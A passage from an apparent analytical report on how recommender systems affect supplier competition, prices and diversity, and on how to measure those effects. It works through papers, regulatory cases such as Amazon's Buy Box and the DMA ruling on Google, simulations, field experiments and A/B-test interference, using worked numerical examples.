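|---|---|---|---|
| A's market share | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| HHI | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Average value of the machine to its buyer | €130 | €140 | €130 |
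| Average price | €100 | €100 | €112 |
| Consumer surplus per buyer | €30 | €40 | €18 |

Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. It rises with match quality (how well products suit their buyers) and falls with price. In the last column, A's maker has used its new prominence to raise the price to €115.

An economist would also want to know whether new suppliers can still enter the market and buyers still have a variety of products to choose from. The surplus of today's buyers doesn't include the value of a better machine that nobody launches because no recommender would show it.

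An evaluator can show that a practice harms competition without measuring all the competition in a market. Nachbar (2026), in *Causation and Power in Antitrust Enforcement*, argues that the question in antitrust law is how specific conduct changes competition, which is narrower but requires evidence of cause and effect. In the coffee machine example, the evaluator would have to find out what buyers would have bought, and at what price, if the recommender hadn't favoured A.

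### Biases that don't need a motive

A platform can weaken competition between its suppliers even when it is trying to give every user the best match. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, explain that a recommender has to estimate people's tastes from incomplete data, and that its estimates tend to be wrong in predictable directions. They describe four such biases and reason about their effects mostly from first principles, so the paper identifies what an evaluator should look for but doesn't show how large the effects are.

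Popularity bias can let the maker of a bestseller charge more or spend less on quality and still keep the top spot. A rival with a realistic chance of becoming the bestseller may cut its price to get there, but if it has almost no chance, it has less reason to compete, and all prices may rise.

Incumbency bias favours established products, so a newcomer with a better product may never get the sales it needs to start being recommended. Fletcher and colleagues expect this barrier to be lower where the recommender relies less on past purchases and more on product descriptions, which are available as soon as a product launches.

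Homogeneity bias means showing a person more of what they have already chosen. Someone who has only been offered pop gets no chance to reveal a taste for jazz, and an unusual new product may not sell enough to cover its development costs. But this bias can also lower prices. If a shopper sees five nearly identical kettles, the makers have little to compete on except price.

Conformity bias, which means giving similar people the same recommendations, can weaken price competition without changing market concentration. Suppose a shop shows running shoe A only to its 500 younger customers and shoe B only to its 500 older ones, and everyone buys the shoe they see. Each shoe has half the market, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 0.5, as it might be if everyone compared both shoes. But either maker could raise its price a little without losing customers to the other. An evaluator could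 detect this lack of competition by checking how often the same person sees both shoes.

These biases aren't always harmful. Popularity can help the best products succeed, and physical shops with limited shelf space also favour bestsellers. It is hard to tell from the logs whether a recommender suggested the most popular item because of bias or because it was the best match. A platform can test this by occasionally recommending less obvious items at random. If people who see a little-known product choose it as often as the bestseller and are just as satisfied, the bestseller's lead probably owes a lot to its visibility.

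### Better matches at higher prices

A recommender can improve matches and raise prices at the same time, so an evaluator has to weigh one effect against the other. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, weighs the two effects with an economic model, comparing a market where consumers follow algorithmic recommendations with one where they have to search for suitable products themselves. According to Fletcher and colleagues, the 2023 version of the model simulates a recommender that uses matrix factorisation. This method predicts the missing entries in a mostly blank table of users and products by assuming that a small number of traits explain everyone's tastes.

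In the most recent summary of the results, Calvano (2026), in *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*, reports that recommenders lead to higher concentration and higher prices than individual search. They also match people with more suitable products and save them expensive searching. An invented example shows why the net effect can differ between products:

| | Value of product found | Price | Cost of searching | Surplus after searching |
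|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones, searching alone | €120 | €90 | €15 | €15 |
| Headphones, with recommender | €130 | €100 | €2 | €28 |
| Kettle, searching alone | €50 | €30 | €2 | €18 |
| Kettle, with recommender | €51 | €35 | €1 | €15 |

Headphone buyers gain even though they pay €10 more, because good headphones are hard to find without help. Kettle buyers lose because most kettles would have suited them and finding one was already easy.

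The result also depends on the baseline. Few large online shops would work without recommendations, so a regulator is more likely to need a comparison between two recommenders. A model in which recommendations raise prices relative to individual search doesn't show which of two recommenders would keep prices lower. The type of algorithm also matters, because one that offers closer substitutes puts more pressure on suppliers to cut prices.

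### When the platform has its own interests

Platforms can also make money by recommending something other than the best match. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) describes recommendation power as a combination of information power and intermediation power. Information power is control over which options people notice and compare. Intermediation power comes from suppliers' dependence on a platform to reach customers. A marketplace that most of a country's shoppers use has both, while a popular reviewer has only information power, because manufacturers can still sell to people who never read reviews.

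To identify a platform's objectives, Franck and Peitz start from an independent-advice benchmark, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the sale would recommend. They then list fifteen other objectives that could lead a platform to depart from it, including earning commission, selling its own products, creating space for adverts and protecting its position as the gateway to customers. The list also includes safety and the public interest, so a departure from the benchmark doesn't prove harm.

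Platforms don't always benefit from favouring their own products. In *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, Drugov and Jeon (2026) study a subscription service that, like Netflix, pays outside studios a fixed fee, so recommending an outside film adds no immediate cost. The service may steer viewers towards its own films to strengthen its position in the next negotiation with those studios. But it may also steer viewers away from its own films if that makes the subscription more valuable to them.

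A second paper by Franck and Peitz, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), sets out several "theories of harm", or hypotheses about how a practice could damage competition and consumers. In one, a platform protects its position as a gateway by giving less visibility to sellers who offer better terms elsewhere.

A German case against Amazon may fit this theory. *A Price Conscious Marketplace and Market Efficiency* describes the competition authority's objection to how Amazon treats independent sellers' offers when Amazon classifies their prices as "significantly high" or "uncompetitive". Amazon excludes these offers from the Buy Box, the prominent panel through which people buy a product, and shows them less in search results. In February 2026 the authority said that Amazon must stop or change this practice within nine months.

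Suppose a seller charges €100 for a garden chair on Amazon and €90 on its own website, where it pays no commission. If Amazon treats €100 as uncompetitive because of the lower price elsewhere, the seller can cut its Amazon price to €90 or raise its website price to €100. Cutting the Amazon price helps Amazon's customers. Raising the website price removes the cheaper alternative, and it would also make it harder for a rival marketplace with lower fees to attract shoppers with lower prices.

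### Testing a theory of harm

Franck and Peitz divide the test into four questions. Applied to the garden chair, an investigator would have to find out:

- how much visibility the seller loses, and how many sales that costs it
- what would have happened under a different rule
- why Amazon treats the offer differently, for example to protect shoppers from overcharging or to protect its own position
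- whether the treatment causes the harm in the theory, in this case higher prices or fewer sales outside Amazon.

The second question is especially difficult because sellers respond to the rule. Franck and Peitz show what a ranking rule might look like with a simple score:

score = v − αp

Here v is the estimated value of the offer to the user, p is its price and α is the weight on price. When α is 1, the rule ranks offers by consumer surplus. When α is 0, it ignores price, which is equivalent to giving sellers' profits as much weight as users' surplus if all the products cost the same to supply.

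Suppose offer X is worth €100 to a user and costs €70, while offer Y is worth €80 and costs €55. When α is 1, X scores 30 and Y scores 25, so the platform recommends X. When α is 2, X scores −40 and Y scores −30, so the platform recommends Y and the user's surplus falls from €30 to €25. An investigator who assumed fixed prices would conclude that the extra weight on price hurts users.

But X's seller can win back the top place by cutting its price to €64, which gives X a score of −28. The user then buys X after all, with a surplus of €36, so the seller's price cut reverses the conclusion. Franck and Peitz warn that this can happen with real ranking rules, and that changing the rule can also affect which suppliers enter the market or stay on the platform.

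In the Amazon case, prices on Amazon alone therefore aren't enough to show the rule's effect on prices, because they could fall while prices on sellers' own websites rise. An investigator would need both, ideally from before and after a change in the rule, along with prices for similar products that the change didn't affect.

### What the Digital Markets Act restricts

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some of these difficulties by banning certain practices outright. It applies to "gatekeepers", the largest platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids them to rank their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, a practice known as self-preferencing, and requires "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory" conditions for ranking. Article 6(2) forbids them to use the non-public data of businesses on the platform to compete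 with those businesses.

Franck and Peitz note that the Act does not regulate recommendation power as such. For example, a gatekeeper that favours whichever outside seller pays the highest commission isn't favouring its own product, though the requirement for fair conditions might still apply. Fletcher and colleagues add that gatekeepers probably can't make their recommenders entirely neutral, because the data are already skewed towards some products. If a platform briefly promotes its own product, that product may become popular enough to keep its lead after the promotion stops.

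In July 2026 the European Commission applied the self-preferencing ban to Google Search. *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026) concludes that Google ranks its own services, including shopping, flights, trains and hotels, more favourably than those of competitors. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports a fine of €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company.

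Google says its richer search results let people book travel directly without paying an intermediary. *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports that the company links the removal of such results to a significant fall in booking rates. That could be a real loss to travellers and hotels, but some of the missing bookings may have gone through other sites. Measuring the effect on consumers would require data on total bookings across all sites, the prices people paid and how well their choices suited them.

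### How creators respond to a ranking

Musicians and video makers usually can't change the price a listener or viewer pays, so they respond to a ranking by changing what they make. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models a market in which creators earn a fixed amount per user and choose what kind of content to produce and how good to make it. The paper works out when creators specialise in different genres and when they all make the same kind.

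Their model covers many creators and users, but a simpler invented example shows the main ideas. Ana and Ben write songs for 100 jazz fans and 100 folk fans, and each earns €1 per listener. They can choose between these songs, with quality rated from 0 to 10:

| Song | Cost | Quality for its own genre's fans | Quality for the other fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz-folk blend | €80 | 6 | 6 |
| Good jazz or folk song | €40 | 7 | 0 |
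| Excellent jazz or folk song | €60 | 10 | 0 |

If the platform recommends the song with the highest average quality to everyone, both songwriters will write a blend. Each gets 100 listeners and a profit of €20. An excellent jazz song has an average quality of only 5, so anyone who wrote one would lose every listener.

If the platform instead recommends whichever song suits each listener best, Ana can write a good jazz song and Ben a good folk song. They still get 100 listeners each, but their profits rise to €60. Listeners gain too, since quality rises from 6 to 7. Neither will write an excellent song, though, because it would cost another €20 and bring no more listeners when each is already the only one writing in their genre.

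Specialisation can therefore improve matches while weakening competition. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that it can let creators make a positive profit, but leave open whether that profit comes at users' expense. They also show that when all creators settle on one genre, that genre maximises the product of users' utilities. The product favours compromises because it is zero if any user gets nothing. With one fan of each genre, the blend in the example scores 6 × 6 = 36, while an excellent jazz song scores 10 × 0 = 0.

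An evaluator who only counted listeners would see no difference between the two rankings, because Ana and Ben each have 100 under both. Real creators know the rule less exactly than Ana and Ben do. In *Online video content creation* (2026), France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, called on platforms to tell video creators more about how their recommendation algorithms work and how they share revenue.

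### Estimating what no experiment observed

Companies seldom test a recommender against a very bad alternative, because they would lose customers. They may instead report how much activity comes through the recommender. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires et al., 2025) cites estimates that recommendations influence about 80% of what people stream on Netflix and generate 35% of Amazon's sales. These figures don't show how much people would have watched or bought without the recommendations.

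In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) address this for Netflix with a structural model. Because such a model describes how people make choices, it can predict what they would do in situations nobody has observed. They fitted it to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users choosing from some 7,000 titles.

In the model, each user chooses one title a day or nothing. Every option has a weight, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total. The weights of titles depend on the user's viewing history, and a recommendation multiplies a title's weight. Suppose that doing something else has a weight of 6, a thriller 2 and a documentary 1, and that a recommendation triples a title's weight:

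| Recommendation | Chance of watching the thriller | Chance of watching the documentary | Chance of watching anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 11% | 33% |
| Thriller | 46% | 8% | 54% |
| Documentary | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Recommending the thriller makes people 24 percentage points more likely to watch it, but total viewing rises by only 21 points because some of them would otherwise have watched the documentary.

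It is hard to separate the effect of a recommendation from the tastes that led Netflix to make it. Zielnicki and colleagues compare users who were identical in the recommender's data but got different suggestions, partly because Netflix adds some randomness to help it learn. They checked their model with an experiment in which eight groups of about a million users saw more of certain categories and less of others. The model's predictions of where viewing would move had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

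They then used the model to replace Netflix's recommender with three alternatives:

| Replacement | Engagement | HHI of viewing | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation, a method Netflix used about ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Netflix's holdback experiment compared its recommender only with a slightly older version. The estimates add comparisons with other alternatives, and suggest that viewing is hardly more concentrated than it would be with random recommendations and much less concentrated than with a list of hits.

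The predictions are less certain than the check suggests, because the experiment changed recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. Replacing them all with random titles would be a far bigger change and might make users stop trusting the recommendations, so the researchers think the true losses would be larger. But they used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so the 4% may overstate Netflix's progress since 2015.

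Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people who are recommended a title on Netflix are so much more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. They attribute 51.3% of the difference to tastes that would have made the first group more likely to watch it anyway, and 6.8% to the effect a recommendation would have on anyone. They attribute the remaining 41.9% to targeting, meaning that Netflix picks people whom the recommendation influences more than average. Moderately popular titles benefit most from targeting. The split depends partly on the model's assumption that a recommendation multiplies a title's weight by the same amount for every user, which usually has more effect on people who already lean towards the title.

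The researchers don't put a value on the benefit to users, and it can't be inferred from prices because subscribers don't pay per title. The model also keeps the catalogue fixed. If Netflix switched to a list of hits, studios might stop making some moderately popular titles, and viewers would then lose more than the model predicts.

### Choosing between recommenders

Users who dislike a platform's recommender usually have to put up with it or leave the platform. Some researchers propose letting users stay on a platform but choose a recommender from another company, an arrangement often called "middleware". In *Decoupled Recommender Systems*, Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025) simulated this idea with ten film suppliers, one of which offered only westerns, and 600 users based on real film ratings.

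Users saw five films a day and had to pick one. The researchers exaggerated the difference in tastes by multiplying interest in westerns by four for the 10% of users who liked them and dividing it by four for everyone else. With only a general recommender, western fans were much less satisfied than other users. The researchers then added a recommender that suggested only westerns, and users could switch between the two every 30 days.

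Western fans became much more satisfied, while other users were about as satisfied as before. The supplier of westerns gained and the other suppliers lost. In one version, users switched recommenders only if their satisfaction fell below a fixed level. In another, they also experimented, and the supplier of westerns gained even more because curious users who tried the specialist recommender had to pick a western.

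The suppliers' losses follow from the rules of the simulation. A supplier receives a net benefit of 0.09 when a film appears in a list and 0.30 when a user picks it. Every user sees five films and picks one, so suppliers together always receive 0.75 per user per day (5 × 0.09 + 0.30), and one can gain only if others lose. In a real market, fans of westerns who finally found something they liked might watch more films. People with no interest in a list could close the app, so a supplier would earn less from curious visitors.

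The simulation also leaves out much of what would determine whether such competition works. Every recommender has access to every film, and none needs enough users to cover its costs. Suppliers can't change prices or make new films. The results show that a specialist recommender could help people with unusual tastes, but not whether it would stay in business or lead suppliers to make more westerns.

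## Measuring effects that build up over time

Suppliers may take months or years to respond to a change in recommendations. Meanwhile, the recommender keeps learning from choices it has influenced, and an evaluator who measures only once can mistake that influence for users' own tastes.

Suppose a listener likes folk and jazz equally, and her music app always suggests whichever she has played more, like the recommender in Fleder and Hosanagar's two-product model. If she accepts half of its suggestions and folk gets ahead by chance, folk settles at about 75% of her plays. An evaluator who looked at her plays then would conclude that she prefers folk by three to one and that the app predicts her choices 75% of the time. Without the app, she would still divide her plays evenly, and any prediction of her next choice would have a 50% chance of being right.

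Longer tests and studies can help measure effects that build up over time, but they are hard to run. In *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, Bauer, Said and Zangerle report from a 2024 seminar that longer online tests often get in the way of a company's other goals. Studies that follow users for months are rare because they take a lot of time and money. Companies often rely instead on early signs of long-term results, like the survey answers Meta used to predict whether people would come back. Outside researchers mostly rely on simulations.

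### The diversity paradox

In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, individuals bought a wider range of products while overall sales became more concentrated. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. In October 2025, Gabriele Barlacchi and colleagues reported the same pattern in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. Four months later, they revised their interpretation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*.

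The newer simulation starts from real records of Amazon purchases by 1,021 people and Last.fm listening by 366. The researchers used six months of records to set up each of eight recommenders, then simulated two years:

1. Each day, every active user picks as many items as that person really bought or played on that day.
2. For each pick, the user follows the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and chooses from its top 20 items.
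3. Otherwise the user chooses independently from a set in which 40% of items are generally popular, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are unfamiliar.
4. At the end of each month, the researchers retrain the recommender on data that include the simulated choices.

They tested adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%. To measure individual diversity, they calculated a Gini coefficient for each user across the items that user had chosen, so a lower coefficient means more even consumption. These invented averages show the pattern they found:

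| Adoption rate | Month 1 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

In month 24, the people who rely most on recommendations have the most varied consumption, but consumption becomes less varied over time at every adoption rate. In the real results, the link between adoption and variety was strong for music but mild for Amazon, where some recommenders slightly reduced variety at intermediate adoption rates. The decline over time appeared with every recommender on both datasets.

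Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual diversity is "illusory" and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. Calling the gain illusory goes too far. Users with different adoption rates differ only in how much they follow the recommender, so comparing them in the same month fairly measures its effect. The decline in diversity over time has no such control group. It also occurred "for all adoption rates", including zero, where users ignore the recommender completely, so something else must cause at least part of it.

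One possible explanation is the rule for independent choices, which keeps offering people their past favourites. Another is the measure itself, if each month's coefficient covers a user's whole history so far, as the definition implies. Suppose a user alternates between buying coffee and buying something she has never bought before. Her coefficient is 0 after two purchases and 0.41 after 20 (ten of coffee and one each of ten other things), although her habits haven't changed.

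The evidence on collective diversity is clearer, at least for Amazon. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient across all items was 0.71 when nobody followed it and 0.95 when everybody did. Raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%.

The same recommender affected concentration much less for music. It appeared to make individual listening more varied, but the most popular artists gained almost no new listeners. People were mainly dividing their plays more evenly among artists they already listened to. An evaluation of whether a recommender helps people discover things should count new items separately.

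### Do corrections for popularity bias last?

A platform can correct popularity bias by reordering its recommendations, but the next round of training might undo the correction. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulated 50 rounds of recommending and retraining. In each round, every user got a list of 30 items and picked one at random.

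The researchers tested two corrections, xQuAD and Calibration. xQuAD brings in items from outside the group of bestsellers that accounts for 80% of past choices. Calibration matches the mix of popular and obscure items in each user's list to the mix in that user's history. A weight from 0 to 1 sets how far the correction overrides the original ranking.

Item popularity has to rise in such a simulation, because every round adds choices. In a simulation using data from the review site Epinions, 8,485 users each picked one of 8,462 items per round, so random recommendations would have added about 50 choices to the average item over 50 rounds. The average popularity of the recommended items rose much faster, so popularity bias was growing.

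With film ratings from MovieLens, both corrections reduced the bias throughout the 50 rounds, but the effect was noticeable only at weights of 0.6 or 0.8. With the sparser Epinions data, they sometimes had little effect even at those weights. xQuAD was often better than Calibration at getting obscure items recommended. This may be because Calibration tries to match each user's history, and as recommendations fill that history with popular items, matching it requires recommending more of them.

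In the simulation, users pick at random from the list, and this rule probably makes both corrections look more durable than they would be in practice. Suppose a correction puts six obscure items in a list of 30. In the simulation, those items get 20% of the picks, and the next version of the recommender learns from those picks. If real users were half as likely to choose each obscure item as each of the others, the six would get only 11%. Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not reflect how people choose.

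### Checking a simulation's assumptions

These results depend on how often people accept recommendations, what they choose without them, and whether their tastes or the catalogue can change. Barlacchi's simulated users always buy as much as the real ones did, so they can't lose interest and leave.

A platform can measure how often people accept recommendations by occasionally shuffling its list at random and recording what users choose from each position. It is harder to measure what people would choose by themselves, because Amazon's recommendations had already influenced the purchases in the Amazon data. Records from people who have turned off personalised recommendations would help, although those people may have unusual tastes.

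Researchers can also simulate a period for which they have real records and compare the two. Barlacchi and colleagues took daily purchase counts from real records, so they could also check whether simulated users repeated purchases as often as real users did. A poor match would show that something is wrong, but a good match wouldn't prove the rules are right, since different rules can produce similar totals. Finally, researchers can change one assumption at a time and report which conclusions still hold.

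Comparing simulations used to be difficult because researchers usually wrote their own software. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) found that researchers had done so in 12 of the 15 earlier studies they reviewed. T-RECS is an open-source package that lets researchers replace one part of a simulation, such as the users or the recommender, and keep the rest. When the team used it to repeat an earlier study by Chaney and colleagues, simulated users became much more alike if the recommender was retrained repeatedly than if it was trained once. The original paper left some details unclear, so the team had to try many versions before getting similar results.

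Lucherini and colleagues then added creators who made more of whatever users had just chosen. Each creator's output became narrower over time with every recommender, including one that recommended items at random. Some recommenders narrowed it more than others, but creators' responses to their audience were enough to cause some narrowing. The random recommender served as a baseline, like Barlacchi's users who ignored all recommendations. Without it, researchers could have blamed the recommender for the whole effect.

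### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

A field experiment suggests that a short campaign can have lasting effects by changing a recommender's training data. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied one of China's largest short-video platforms, which had asked 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. It stopped boosting the videos for each user once one had appeared in their feed.

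The researchers compared 100,000 people from this group with a control group of 100,000. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only 18.5% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The estimated effect on people who received one because of the experiment was therefore much larger, a 93% increase in late-night use.

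The effect shrank after the campaign but didn't disappear. These estimates use weekly totals, which give a slightly lower figure for the campaign itself:

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No significant change |

If the platform had counted only how many people watched the reminders, it could have called the campaign a success.

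Luo and colleagues believe the reminders retrained the recommender. In their account, it had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos, and it showed them so few that it had little chance to correct the mistake. Their responses to the reminders supplied the missing data. The researchers' model describes the correction as follows:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true preference

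Here ω is the weight of the new data, between 0 and 1. The platform changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold, which represents the resources an update requires. Suppose the old estimate is 0.2, the true preference is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary viewing, with ω at 0.1, moves the estimate to 0.24, so the recommendations stay the same. The campaign, with ω at 0.5, moves it to 0.40. The platform then recommends more celebrity videos and keeps doing so after the reminders stop.

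The researchers didn't observe the recommender being updated, so they looked for evidence that would distinguish their explanation from others. Over the next eight weeks, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group, anime's was 2.5% higher and books' was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment. If the reminders had only been persuasive or novel, their effect should have faded quickly and left the rest of the feed unchanged.

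People watched a larger share of the videos recommended to them, but the increase occurred in almost every category and had no significant link to celebrity content. If the reminders had also worked as advertising that gave people a taste for celebrity content, the increase should have been largest in related categories. The researchers think the recommender had also become better at choosing videos within each category. Viewing of live streams, which the video recommender doesn't select, didn't change, so people hadn't simply become more attached to the app.

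Some of the evidence fits their account less well. After the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6%, from 2.03% to 2.04%, much less than the share for games did. The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed this pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

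Later bedtimes might explain much of the result. Someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing so, and the platform uses the time of day to rank videos. More late-night viewing could therefore bring people more games and fewer books even if the recommender had learned nothing new about them. It would also explain why the effect was concentrated at night, whereas better recommendations should be useful at any hour. The lack of change in live-stream viewing counts against this explanation, but only slightly if there is little to watch live between 1 and 5 a.m.

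Comparing the groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations. A more direct test would be to show the reminders to two groups but train the recommender on only one group's responses. If late-night use stayed high only in that group, retraining would be the likely cause. The platform would need a separate model for each group, because a shared model could apply what it learned from one group to the other.

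### How one group affects the other

Shared models can cause this kind of interference even in ordinary A/B tests. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a field experiment in which a new algorithm recommended recently published content more often to some users. The control group also started to consume more of it, although its algorithm hadn't changed, because both groups' behaviour trained the same model. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't show how outcomes would differ if everyone had the new algorithm rather than nobody, which is what a platform needs to know.

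Creators can carry effects between groups too. Suppose 20% of new videos on a platform are designed to provoke outrage. The old ranking shows them in proportion to their number, and a new ranking shows them 1.5 times as often. Creators respond by making more of them, and their share of new videos would reach 28% if everyone had the new ranking:

| Users with the new ranking | Outrage share of new videos | Share seen with the old ranking | Share seen with the new ranking |
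|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | |
| Half | 24% | 24% | 36% |
| All | 28% | | 42% |

A test on half of the users would measure an increase in exposure of 12 percentage points. Launching the new ranking for everyone would raise exposure by 22 points, from 20% to 42%. The test misses almost half of the effect because the control group also sees the additional outrage videos.

Interference can also make an effect look too large. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) discusses algorithms that promote creators' videos within a fixed budget. If a creator has paid for 1,000 views and the new algorithm delivers 700 of them to treated users, only 300 remain for an equally large control group. The test would show a large gain, but the creator would still get 1,000 views if everyone had the new algorithm. The paper recommends randomly assigning creators instead of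 viewers in such cases. Feedback loops can still cause interference in tests that randomise suppliers, as *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) discusses.

### Comparing the remedies

The outrage example can show how well different designs would recover the full effect of 22 points, if creators respond in proportion to how much of their audience has the new ranking:

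| Design | Share seen with the old ranking | Share seen with the new ranking | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test on half of users | 24.0% | 36.0% | 12.0 points |
| Long holdback of 5% of users | 27.6% | 41.4% | 13.8 points |
| Whole markets, with a tenth of viewing across groups | 21.4% | 39.8% | 18.4 points |
| Users and creators split together | 20.0% | 42.0% | 22.0 points |

A long holdback is good at detecting slow changes in users' habits, but it hardly detects changes in what creators make. Creators respond to the 95% of users who have the new ranking, and the other 5% see the results too. The platform must also decide whether to retrain the old recommender. If it retrains it on everyone's data, the old recommender learns from behaviour that the new ranking has influenced. If it doesn't retrain it, the old recommender gets worse with age, which makes the new one look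 better. The holdback should also start before its users experience the change, because the effects can persist after the change is reversed. On X, people who switched the algorithm off went on following much the same kinds of account.

Another option is to give everyone in a city, language community or other market the same ranking. This works best when creators and their audiences are mostly in the same market. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) cites a pricing experiment on Airbnb in which Holtz and colleagues similarly randomised clusters instead of individuals to reduce interference.

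The main drawback of comparing whole markets is lower precision, because a platform with 100 million users may have only 20 suitable markets. Suppose average daily use varies between markets with a standard deviation of five minutes. With ten markets in each group, the margin of error would be more than four minutes, far too large to detect the half-minute gains that companies look for in ordinary tests. Data from before the experiment can reduce the margin, but a local holiday or a rival's launch can still distort the result.

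The video platform Kwai does not need separate markets because it splits both users and creators into treated and control groups. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes the design, in which control users receive videos only from control creators and treated users only from treated creators. One experiment can therefore measure both watch time and the number of creators who upload. In the outrage example, control creators would have no reason to change what they make, so the test would measure the full effect.

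When an experiment splits users and creators into separate groups, each user loses access to some creators and each creator loses some of their audience. If a group contains 10% of creators, its users may lose most of their favourites and may watch less for that reason alone. Creators can also copy successful videos from the other group. *The Price of Isolation* examines how to estimate the overall loss to the platform's users and creators from such a split.

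These designs prevent interference through shared training data only if each group also has its own model. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* describes complete separation as often infeasible. Even where it is possible, a small group's model would have less data to learn from, so its recommendations could be worse regardless of the new ranking.

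## Combining the measures into one judgement

Even with perfect measurements of every effect of a new ranking, a platform might not know whether to launch it. If viewers gain and small creators lose, someone has to decide whether the gain is worth the loss. Besides metrics, a framework therefore specifies whose interests count, which outcomes represent those interests, what evidence is good enough, and who decides when the outcomes conflict.

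### Three frameworks

*Evaluating Recommender Systems* (Zangerle and Bauer, 2022) offers a checklist called FEVR (Framework for EValuating Recommender systems). *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) starts from the groups a recommender affects, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray and colleagues) starts from values such as privacy, safety and well-being.

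| | FEVR | Multistakeholder evaluation | Value-based approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count | Whichever groups the evaluator names | Six types of stakeholder | Everyone the system affects, including non-users |
| Which outcomes | Properties such as accuracy and diversity | Metrics that each group has helped to check | Values turned into metrics |
| What evidence | A hypothesis, tested offline, in user studies or online | Interviews to find out what people value, then whatever suits the application | User research, A/B tests and continued monitoring |
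| Who decides conflicts | Doesn't say | Leaves open | Describes several options but no agreed process |

Zangerle and Bauer illustrate FEVR with a fictitious music recommender that should give listeners more varied songs without losing accuracy. The evaluators choose an offline test on a dataset of two billion plays. Filling in the checklist exposes weak assumptions, such as that listeners want more variety and would notice it. The plan lists catalogue coverage among the properties to evaluate, but its metrics measure only accuracy and the diversity of each list, so the test couldn't show whether more artists were getting recommended. Zangerle and Bauer don't mention this gap. FEVR also has no rule for a case where diversity rises and accuracy falls.

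Burke and colleagues propose that the evaluator ask each affected group, including artists, what it values, turn the answers into goals and metrics, and have members of the group check that the metrics can distinguish good results from bad ones. The groups include consumers, providers, the platform itself, people "upstream" such as songwriters who earn royalties, people "downstream" such as concert venues, and third parties such as regulators.

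One hypothetical metric measures whether a recommender helps a musician build an audience. The evaluator counts the people outside the musician's regular audience who played a recommended song to the end, then divides by the number of regular listeners. With 200 such people and 1,000 regular listeners, the score is 0.2. Burke and colleagues describe several ways to combine metrics like this one with others, but they leave who has the final say to future research.

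Stray and colleagues describe how a company might build a value into its product, using the example of making a news recommender show more political diversity. The team looks for possible side effects, defines a metric, compares designs, builds one and tests it. It then sets a "guardrail", a limit on how much later changes may reduce diversity, and keeps monitoring the results. If diversity rises but engagement falls, the staff negotiate. Stray and colleagues list as an open problem the lack of a widely agreed process for such trade-offs.

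Few researchers use frameworks of this kind. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, cite a review of papers from 2017 to 2022 about evaluation, in which 32% of the papers used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. They don't want everyone to adopt one framework, because they think standard procedures would crowd out other useful kinds of research.

### Three decision rules

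Once an evaluator has the measures, a weighted sum is the most familiar way to combine them. X's ranking does the same with predicted actions. The evaluator multiplies each measure m by a weight w, which is negative for harms, and picks the option with the highest total:

V = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

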